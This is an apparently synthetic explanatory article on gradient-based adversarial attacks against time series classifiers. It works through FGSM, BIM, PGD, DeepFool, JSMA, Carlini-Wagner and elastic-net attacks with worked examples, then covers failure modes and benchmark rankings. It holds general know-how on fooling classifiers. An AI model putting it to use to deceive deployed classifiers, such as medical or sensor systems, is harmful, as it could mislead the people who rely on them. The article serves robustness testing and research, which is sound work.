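# Gradient-based adversarial perturbations of time series classifiers, and what their patterns show

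## Time series classifiers and the idea of an adversarial perturbation

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, the load on a power grid, or the motion of a runner's wrist. A time series classifier is a model that assigns a label to such a sequence, for instance "normal rhythm" or "arrhythmia". An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the sequence that makes the classifier give a wrong label, although a person would see little difference. Gradient-based methods use the classifier's derivatives to find that change.

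The method dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradient optimisation to produce such inputs, by the account of NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Most of the early work attacked image classifiers, and time series came later. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*: a neural network correctly identifies a coffee sample as Robusta from its spectrum, and after a slight perturbation of the curve it labels the same sample Arabica, the more expensive bean. (The coffee series runs along a spectrum rather than a clock. The methods only need the values to have an order.)

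### From a series to a label

A univariate time series is an ordered list of T real values, x = (x₁, …, x_T). For example, each series in the ItalyPowerDemand dataset is one day of hourly electricity demand, so T = 24. The dataset belongs to the UCR archive, a collection of benchmark datasets that the University of California, Riverside, maintains.

A multivariate series records several quantities at once, so it forms a grid with one row for each quantity, or channel, and one column for each time step. For the BasicMotions dataset, four students wore a smartwatch while they stood, walked, ran or played badminton. According to *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018), an accelerometer and a gyroscope each took readings on three axes, ten times a second for ten seconds. Each recording is therefore a grid of 6 channels by 100 steps, or 600 numbers, with one of four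 labels. The dataset is small, with 40 recordings for training and 40 for testing, according to *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026).

A neural network turns the grid into a label in three stages. It first computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

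The label is the class with the highest logit, and therefore the highest probability. Suppose a smartwatch recording gets the logits 2 for walking, 1 for running, 0 for standing and −1 for badminton. Softmax gives walking a probability of about 0.64 and running about 0.24, so the label is "walking". If a change to the input lowers the first logit by 0.6 and raises the second by 0.6, the label becomes "running". To change the label, an attack has to make another class's logit the highest, so only the differences between logits matter.

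### Convolutional and recurrent networks

A convolutional network slides filters, which are short lists of weights, along the time axis. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz (2020) gives the simplest case, a filter with three weights of one third each, which produces a moving average. Training finds weights that separate the classes better than a moving average would. Each filter produces a new series, and the next layer slides its own filters over all of these series.

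*Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression* (Mohammadi Foumani, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard design, the fully convolutional network. It has three convolutional layers with 128, 256 and 128 filters, of lengths 8, 5 and 3, so each value output by the third layer depends on only 14 consecutive input steps (1 + 7 + 4 + 2). The network then averages each of the 128 resulting series over time (global average pooling) and computes the logits from these averages. The residual network, or ResNet, is a related, deeper design with nine convolutional layers and shortcut connections that carry a block's input past the block.

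Global average pooling keeps the number of weights low but discards most of the information about when a pattern occurred. *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* (2021) treats this as a problem because the same local pattern can mean different things early and late in a series.

A recurrent network processes the series one step at a time and carries a state forward. The most common kind, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, keeps a memory cell c and updates it at every step t:

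$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot g_t$$

Here g is new content computed from the current input and the previous state. The gates f and i, computed from the same two things, are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory stays and how much new content enters. A third gate controls how much of the memory reaches the output. After the last step, a final layer can turn the state into logits.

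In earlier recurrent networks, which had no gates, the derivative for an early step is a product of many factors, one for each later step, and this product tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large. Gates reduce this problem, but Mohammadi Foumani and colleagues still list it, along with slow training, among the reasons why few researchers use recurrent networks for classification. The problem also affects attacks, because a gradient-based perturbation will fall mostly on late steps if the derivatives for early steps are tiny.

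Newer classifiers handle long sequences with attention, which relates distant steps directly, or with other methods. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) note in *GENADA* that no architecture performs best on every dataset. The attacks require only a model with useful derivatives.

### The input gradient

Training needs a number that expresses how wrong the model is. For classification this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y:

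$$J(x, y) = -\log p_y$$

In the smartwatch example, the loss is 0.44 before the change and 0.94 after it. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which computes the derivative of J with respect to each weight and moves the weight a little in the opposite direction.

Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer. At each layer, it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's weights and with respect to the layer's input. It uses the input derivative to calculate the derivatives for the layer before. The first layer's input is the time series, so applying the rule once more gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every value in the series. For the smartwatch recording, a single forward and backward pass yields all 600 derivatives, which together make up the input gradient.

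An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes approximately as

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_{c,t} \delta_{c,t}\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{c,t}}$$

where c runs over channels and t over time steps. If each δ has the same sign as its derivative, every term raises the loss, and 600 terms that are each negligible can add up to a wrong label. The approximation gets worse as δ grows, which is why many attacks take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

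### Two forms of the adversarial problem

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide gradient-based attacks into two families. A minimal-perturbation attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the model's label for } x+\delta \text{ is not } y$$

A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size ε in advance and does the most damage it can within it:

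$$\max_\delta J(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The first returns a distance for each input, and the second returns a success or a failure at the chosen ε. Neither problem has a closed-form solution for a neural network, so attacks search for a solution. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the distance an attack finds is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimum. An attack may fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

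Both problems need a measure of size, and three are in common use, each taken over all channels and steps:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

In a univariate series of 100 steps, one perturbation might add 0.1 at every step and another might add 1 at only one step. Both have an L2 norm of 1, but the first has a smaller L∞ norm (0.1 against 1) and a larger L1 norm (10 against 1). An attacker with an L∞ limit can therefore change every step by up to that limit, while an L1 penalty favours a few large changes. Cinà and colleagues likewise order the norms from sparse perturbations under L1 to dense ones under L∞. So part of the pattern in any perturbation comes from the choice of norm rather than from the model.

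The meaning of ε also depends on the scale of the data. Many classifiers work on z-normalised series, where preprocessing has subtracted the mean and divided the result by the standard deviation. On such a series, ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Knowledge, aims and scores

The attacks described so far are white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute its gradients. NIST defines the term more broadly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The main reason to study such a strong attacker, which NIST also gives, is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs.

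One way around that limit is transfer, in which a perturbation made for one model also works against another. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to make a perturbation, and applies that perturbation to the target. Baronov and colleagues explain that this often works because models trained for the same task can have similar gradient directions. A universal perturbation is a single fixed δ that changes a model's prediction for many different series.

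An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier predicts one chosen class, and it usually works by lowering the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. With only two classes, the two goals are the same.

Two scores summarise the results over a test set. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose predicted class the attack changes as intended. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues define robust accuracy as 1 minus the success rate, which holds only if inputs the model already got wrong count as successes. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 series correctly and an attack flips 45 of those. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 55% if the ten series that were wrong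 from the start count as successes, and 50% if they are left out. Both scores also depend on ε, and Scionis and colleagues show that changing ε can change how models rank.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective against strong attacks, though it usually reduces accuracy on clean data somewhat and requires a lot of computation.

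### Where time series differ from images

All of this carries over from images to time series with the same formulas. The assumption that a change with a small norm is inconspicuous and harmless carries over less well.

The most obvious difference between time series and images is that a perturbation is easier to see in a time series. One altered value in a plotted curve stands out as a spike, whereas a viewer rarely notices one altered pixel among many thousands. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, compare changing a single point of a series to changing a whole line of an image. They offer this as an intuition, and it is reasonable because a plot uses its full height to show one value per step.

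Neighbouring steps in a time series are also correlated. Body temperature, for example, does not jump up and down between consecutive readings, so a perturbation that alternates in sign from step to step can look wrong even when each change is tiny. Baronov and colleagues name smoothness and physical plausibility as constraints on attacks against time series.

The channels of a time series can have different units. The smartwatch's accelerometer measures acceleration and its gyroscope measures rotation, so a single ε for both has no physical meaning unless someone rescales the data first. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a two-channel classifier at the particle physics laboratory CERN. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, they give each channel its own budget. They also allow for disturbances that affect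 both channels at once, because both sensors respond to the same particle beam.

The norms are worst at measuring differences in timing. In a flat series with one spike of height 1, shifting the spike by a single step changes two values, so the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 1.41. Deleting the spike changes one value and has an L2 norm of 1. By this measure, a trivial delay is a larger change than the loss of the only event in the recording. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) also conclude in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* that a perturbation within a norm limit can turn a series into a real member of another class. In that case, the classifier's new label is correct and the example is not adversarial.

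Anyone can check whether a perturbation δ fools a classifier by running x + δ through it, provided the true label has stayed the same. It is harder to tell from the perturbation's location what the model uses. Suppose the perturbation that changes the prediction from "walking" to "running" falls almost entirely in the fourth second of one accelerometer axis. A perturbation map, which plots the size of the change at each time step and channel, would show a single patch there. That patch doesn't establish that the classifier recognises walking by that second, because an L1 penalty could have produced the concentration. A large derivative there shows only that a slight change would move the output, not that the prediction depends on the information in that second.

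## The main gradient-based attacks and the patterns each produces

The norm's contribution to a perturbation's pattern is easiest to see in a linear classifier, because the smallest perturbation can be calculated by hand. Most attacks on neural networks repeat that calculation: they treat the network as linear over a short distance, take a step, and calculate again.

### One linear score, three smallest perturbations

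Take a series of four steps and a two-class classifier that computes the score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = (0.5,\,-2,\,1,\,0.5)$$

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. Suppose f(x) = 2 for one series. The derivative of the score at each step is the weight for that step, so a perturbation δ changes the score by exactly 0.5δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃ + 0.5δ₄. The attack must make this sum equal −2 to bring the series to the boundary between the classes, and any further decrease flips the label.

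The L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any step. When one step moves, the others can move just as far without increasing the norm, so the best perturbation moves every step by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. The absolute weights add up to 4, so each step has to move by 2/4 = 0.5. The resulting perturbation is (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

Under the L1 norm, a unit of change counts the same at every step, so the attack should put the whole change at the step where a unit has the most effect. That is the second step, where raising the value by 1 lowers the score by 2, so the perturbation is (0, 1, 0, 0).

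The L2 norm squares each change, so a large change at one step costs more than the same total spread over several. The best compromise makes each change proportional to its weight:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w = -\frac{2}{5.5}\, w \approx (-0.18,\ 0.73,\ -0.36,\ -0.18)$$

Each perturbation is the smallest by its own measure and larger than necessary by the other two:

| Perturbation | L∞ norm | L2 norm | L1 norm |
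|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | **0.50** | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (−0.18, 0.73, −0.36, −0.18) | 0.73 | **0.85** | 1.45 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

The three perturbation maps differ even though they come from the same four weights. The L∞ map is flat, the L2 map is graded with a peak at the second step, and the L1 map is a single point. A reader who saw only the flat map might wrongly conclude that the classifier treats all four steps alike, and a reader who saw only the single point might wrongly conclude that it ignores the other three. The graded map does show the relative sizes of the weights, but only because the gradient of a linear model is the same at every input.

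### The first attack: a search for the smallest change

A neural network has no formula of this kind, so an attack has to search. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set up a minimal-perturbation attack that looks for the smallest L2 change that makes an image classifier predict a chosen class t. The condition "the label is t" either holds or fails, so it has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty:

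$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\| + J(x+\delta, t)$$

The loss J is low when the model gives class t a high probability. The constant c determines how heavily the attack penalizes changes to the input. If c is too high, the best solution doesn't change the predicted label, and if it is too low, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that makes the model predict t. The solver, L-BFGS, uses successive gradients to estimate the objective's curvature.

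The original attack also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. A z-normalised time series has no such fixed range, so an attack must either drop this limit or take its limits from the sensor.

With this search, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every network and every image they tried. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters far more than its size. Some perturbations also transferred between digit classifiers, with those made for one causing error rates of 2% to 87% on the others.

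### The fast gradient sign method

The search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It is a fixed-budget attack under the L∞ norm. If g is the input gradient of the loss, the loss rises by approximately the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The budget allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the others, so each product is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the sign of gᵢ:

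$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass. With ε = 0.25 on pixels between 0 and 1, it raised a linear digit classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM moves every value with a non-zero derivative up or down by exactly ε, so the sizes of the changes don't show where the model is sensitive. The perturbation jumps by 2ε wherever the derivative changes sign between neighbouring time steps, which is why some attacks on heart recordings smooth it.

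Even the signs can be hard to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression trained to distinguish 3s from 7s. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for this linear model, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was the signs of the model's weights, yet they wrote that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

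### Why long series can be easier to attack

With the FGSM perturbation, each product gᵢδᵢ equals ε|gᵢ|, so the first-order effect of an L∞ budget is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} g \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

If a series has n steps and the average absolute derivative is m, the effect equals εmn. For a fixed budget ε per step, the effect therefore grows in proportion to the length of the series. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument for images with many pixels.

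Suppose an attack has to lower a score by 2, and the average derivative is 0.1 per step. Then ε must be about 0.83 for a day of hourly electricity demand, which has 24 steps, but only 0.02 for a series of 1,000 steps. On z-normalised data, these values are in standard deviations, so the first perturbation is plainly visible and the second is very small.

The effect of random noise grows much more slowly with the length of the series because most of the changes it causes cancel out. If every step moves by +ε or −ε at random and the derivatives are of similar size, the typical effect is about εm√n. At 1,000 steps, this is roughly 32εm, compared with 1,000εm when each step moves by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

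The advantage also depends on the norm. Under an L2 budget of ε, the first-order effect is ε times the L2 norm of the gradient. If the derivatives are similar in size, that norm grows only with the square root of the series length. Under an L1 budget of ε, the effect is ε times the largest single derivative, so extra time steps help only if one of them has a larger derivative than all the rest.

All this assumes that the derivative per step stays about the same as series get longer, which isn't true of every network. Global average pooling, which the fully convolutional network uses, divides each position's contribution by the length of the series. If the length doubles, each derivative roughly halves, so the sum of their absolute values hardly changes. In a recurrent network, the derivatives for early steps may be close to zero, so the extra steps may add little. Length is a reason to suspect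 that a classifier is vulnerable, and computing the L1 norm of its gradient is a quick way to check.

The formula is also only a first-order estimate. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by examining how a network's output changes along a straight line from an input. Many networks are linear in pieces, with a different slope in each piece. The original input and its FGSM version lay in different pieces, and the output was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the target class's logit along the line from an input to its adversarial version and found a mostly linear trend, with a correlation above 0.9. These findings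 are compatible because a path made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight. The estimate is good enough for choosing a direction, but it may be quite inaccurate about how far to move the input.

### Repeated small steps: BIM and PGD

If the slope changes along the way, an attack should take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. The basic iterative method, or BIM, does this. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016):

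$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The step size α is smaller than the budget ε. If a value moves more than ε from its original, the clipping function returns it to that limit. For pixels with values from 0 to 255, the paper used a step size of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of 8 therefore gives 10 steps, which is enough for a pixel to reach the limit.

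The size of a BIM perturbation can now vary across time steps, but it reflects how steadily the derivative kept its sign over the iterations rather than how large the derivative was. With a limit of ε = 0.1 and a step size of α = 0.03, the total change at a time step where the sign stays the same is 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, and then 0.12, which clipping reduces to 0.10. Where the sign alternates, the change stays near zero. A time step with a tiny derivative and a steady sign therefore reaches the same limit as the most sensitive step in the series.

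Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes BIM and also has a fixed budget. After each step it projects the perturbation back to the nearest point within the budget, by clipping each value for L∞ or shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε for L2. PGD usually also starts from a random point within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents an attack library that implements BIM as PGD with the L∞ norm and no random start. L2 PGD typically steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a set length, so its map is graded.

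In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD on several images, using 100,000 random starting points within the budget for each. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD finds about the worst case that any gradient-based method can find, but allowed that rare, much worse points might exist.

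They also found that the final points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. So different PGD runs can do similar amounts of damage while changing different parts of the input. They tested image classifiers, and time series classifiers may behave differently. But anyone interpreting a PGD map should run the attack from several random starts and check that the same regions stand out each time.

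PGD also became the standard attack for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD examples and reported that, under the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was above 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs.

### DeepFool

The same idea of recomputing a linear approximation also gives a minimal-perturbation attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with two classes and a score f whose sign gives the label. At each point they treat f as linear and take the shortest L2 step to the boundary:

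$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x_i)$$

On the four-step linear example, this gives (−0.18, 0.73, −0.36, −0.18) in one iteration. On a network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so DeepFool recomputes it and steps again until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of these steps, lengthened by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each competing class and moves towards the nearest. The estimate for class k is the gap between the predicted class's logit and class k's logit, divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. The smartwatch recording has logits of 2 for walking, 1 for running, 0 for standing and −1 for badminton. If the gradient difference has a norm of 2 for running, 8 for standing and 4 for badminton, the distances are 1/2 = 0.5, 2/8 = 0.25 and 3/4 = 0.75.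 DeepFool therefore moves towards standing, even though running has the second-highest probability.

On a digit classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the input's L2 norm, compared with 100% for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%. Using the L2 norm favours DeepFool somewhat, because DeepFool minimises it and FGSM does not. DeepFool takes the best step at each iteration, so it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation.

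Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give versions of DeepFool for other norms. The L∞ version changes every value by the same magnitude and reproduces the flat solution (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) on the linear example. Two DeepFool maps of the same recording can therefore be flat or graded depending on the norm, so interpreting a map requires knowing the norm as well as the attack.

### The Jacobian saliency attack

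Some attacks aim to change as few values as possible, however large each change is. The number of changed values is called the L0 norm, although it isn't strictly a norm. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues designed a targeted attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015).

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every input value. The smartwatch classifier has four classes (walking, running, standing and badminton) and 600 input values, so its table has 4 × 600 entries. From this table, JSMA computes a saliency score for raising input value i to reach target class t:

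$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The score is zero unless raising the value increases the target class's output and lowers the sum of the other classes' outputs. A similar formula covers values that the attack should lower. JSMA changes the highest-scoring value by a fixed amount, recomputes the table, and repeats until the model predicts the target class or the number of changed values reaches a limit. Despite this limit, it is designed as a minimal-perturbation attack.

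In practice very few single values meet both conditions, so JSMA looks for pairs that meet them together. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the sum of the other classes, while a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but their combined derivatives, 4.5 and −5.9, meet both. (The example assumes that F stands for logits. Probabilities always sum to 1, so each pixel's two derivatives would cancel exactly.) The search over pairs is manageable for a short series, since 600 values form about 180,000 pairs, but Carlini and Wagner could not run it on large photographs.

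On handwritten digits, JSMA made the classifier output the target class 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. In the main demonstration, it raised each pixel it selected to full intensity. Similar changes to a time series would appear as a few conspicuous spikes.

A sparse pattern found by greedy search can include points that did not need to change, so it is not a reliable list of the points that matter. Carlini and Wagner compared their own L0 attack with JSMA on the same digit classifier. For randomly chosen target classes, JSMA changed 56 pixels on average and their attack changed 16, so most of the pixels JSMA altered were not needed to change the label.

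### The Carlini-Wagner attack

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* returned to the penalty form of 2013 and asked which loss works best in it. Carlini and Wagner compared seven. The best gave perturbations about a third of the size that the worst gave, and the worst was the cross-entropy that earlier attacks had used. The final attack uses logits in place of probabilities:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

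Here Z stands for the logits and t for the target class. For the smartwatch recording with running as the target, the highest other logit is 2 and the running logit is 1, so the inner difference starts at 1 and reaches zero when the two logits are equal. With κ = 0, the second term then stays at zero, and only the first term matters, which shrinks the perturbation to the smallest size that works. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the running logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ. These high-confidence examples have larger perturbations but can transfer better to other models.

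The attack chooses c by binary search and runs thousands of gradient steps for each candidate value. This made it 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 attacks, but it succeeded on every image and produced smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, its average L2 norm was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, when both attacks could pick the easiest wrong class. The pattern is graded, as with any L2 attack.

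The L0 version runs the L2 attack, freezes the least important pixel at its original value, and repeats with the remaining pixels. To rank the pixels, Carlini and Wagner multiply each pixel's change by its derivative at the attacked input, which estimates how much that change contributed to the result. When they ranked by the size of the change alone, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels. A perturbation map shows only the size of each change, so it is an imperfect guide to which changes were important.

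### The elastic-net attack

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 term to the Carlini-Wagner objective:

$$\min_\delta \; c \cdot f(x+\delta, t) + \beta\,\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

The function f is the same logit loss, and the formula reduces to the Carlini-Wagner attack when β = 0. EAD stands for elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks, named after the statistical method that combines the two penalties. The L1 term has a corner at zero that ordinary gradient descent handles badly, so each iteration includes a thresholding step that sets small changes to exactly zero.

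The linear example shows how β alters the map. The smallest perturbation under the combined penalty that lowers the score by 2 is

- (−0.18, 0.73, −0.36, −0.18) for β = 0
- (0, 0.9, −0.2, 0) for β = 1
- (0, 1, 0, 0) for β = 2 or more

As β increases, the first and fourth steps disappear first, then the third, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A few isolated peaks in an elastic-net map therefore support ranking those steps highest in effect per unit of change near this input, but they don't show that the rest of the series is irrelevant, because a smaller β might have filled in the gaps.

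EAD succeeded about as often as the Carlini-Wagner attack on ordinary networks, and its examples transferred better. On MNIST, EAD examples made for an undefended network fooled a defended one nearly 99% of the time.

### How attacks fail

The defended network in that experiment used defensive distillation, which trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, such as 100, and removes the division afterwards. In early tests, this defence reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but attacks on distilled networks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

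Carlini and Wagner traced the failures to saturation of the loss. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. On their digit classifier, the average L1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. If the correct class's logit was previously 5 above a wrong class's, the wrong class had a probability of about 0.7%. With a lead of 500, that probability is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the ideal one, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the correct class leads every other class by that much, all these differences round to zero, and backpropagation yields an input gradient of zeros. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original input.

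Defensively distilled networks still have adversarial examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses logits, succeeded on 100% of inputs under all three norms it covers, with perturbations only slightly larger than for undefended networks. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T, as in training, also made the 2013 L-BFGS attack succeed. FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Large logits can make gradients vanish in any very confident classifier, so a time series model may resist FGSM for that reason alone.

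A poor step size is a second cause of failure. If a BIM attack takes 10 steps of 0.001, no value can move by more than 0.01, so the attack uses at most a tenth of a budget of 0.1. If the steps are too large, the attack jumps over narrow regions where the label would change. FGSM is the extreme case, since it takes only one step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some datasets FGSM failed to fool a network on some inputs even with a very large ε. This makes sense because a larger ε only moves the input further along the direction computed at the start.

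The penalty attacks have a related difficulty with c. For one loss based on cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner measured a typical gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. A value of c large enough to move the input away from the original image is far too large near the boundary, where the loss term outweighs the penalty on the perturbation's size and the attack overshoots.

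Attacks can also get stuck in local optima, points where every small step makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Restarting from random points helps. Carlini and Wagner choose these points from a ball around the original input, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

An attack can also perform poorly because of faults in its software. Cinà and colleagues compared different implementations of the same attack and scored each out of 100 for how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any attack had found. One improved version of PGD scored about 91 in its original code and about 26 in another library. The second implementation used five random starts instead of one and ran out of model evaluations before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. They also suggest a simple test for faults, which is to measure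 the attack's success rate with no limit on ε. An attacker who can change the input without limit can replace it with an example of another class, so any rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack. One attack in the benchmark succeeded only 38% of the time.

An attack can go wrong in many ways, so a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that, even with PGD, one can never be certain of having found the worst case. Showing that no perturbation within a budget works requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder than running an attack.

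### Which attacks researchers now prefer

The eight attacks above date from 2013 to 2017, and most have stronger successors. The broadest comparison is AttackBench, in which Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A score of 100 means that an attack always found the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. These were the leaders on CIFAR-10:

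| Norm | Leading attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4 |
| L1 | PDPGD, APGD | 93.2, 90.9 |
| L2 | DDN, APGD | 92.9, 92.9 |
| L∞ | APGD (targeted version), APGD | 97.6, 97.5 |

APGD is PGD with a step size that adapts to progress. It is a fixed-budget attack, but Cinà and colleagues combined it with a search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds. DDN separates the direction of each step from the size of the perturbation. It shrinks the allowed size whenever the current input fools the model and enlarges it otherwise. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, extends this idea to all four norms and ranked among the top five in most of the comparisons. PDPGD adjusts the balance between loss and distance as it runs, so it needs no separate search for c. σ-zero replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a gradient.

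The older attacks did much worse on the same test. FGSM scored 62.9 under L∞, and one widely used implementation of DeepFool scored 40.6 under L2. The Carlini-Wagner attack, once the strongest L2 attack, was not in the top five for that norm. Of the older attacks, elastic-net did better, scoring 90.7 under L1 on the ImageNet photo collection with less than a third of the permitted computation. Cinà and colleagues found that the best attacks tend to share two features. Nearly all of them normalise the gradient, so their steps don't shrink when the gradient does, and none of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size. Both features address problems that made earlier attacks fail.

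No single attack reached 100, so a combination should do better. The usual combination is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. In 2026 Scionis and colleagues built combinations of minimal-perturbation attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 held-out defended image classifiers. Under L2, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under L1, it did so on 8 with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. Under L∞, it did so on 10, and AutoAttack did better on the other three.

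Minimal-perturbation attacks also return a distance for every input, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every ε. This is useful because the ranking of defences can change with ε. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from RobustBench's usual value under L2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places.

The evidence supports measuring a classifier's robustness with a combination of recent attacks, or with APGD and a search over ε if only one attack is practical. All of this evidence comes from images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Neither comparison includes series whose channels have different units or recurrent networks with vanishing early gradients, and neither requires perturbations to be smooth. Both rank attacks only by how small their perturbations are, and the best L0 and L2 attacks by that criterion will still produce different maps of the same model.

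## The first large test, on 85 benchmark datasets

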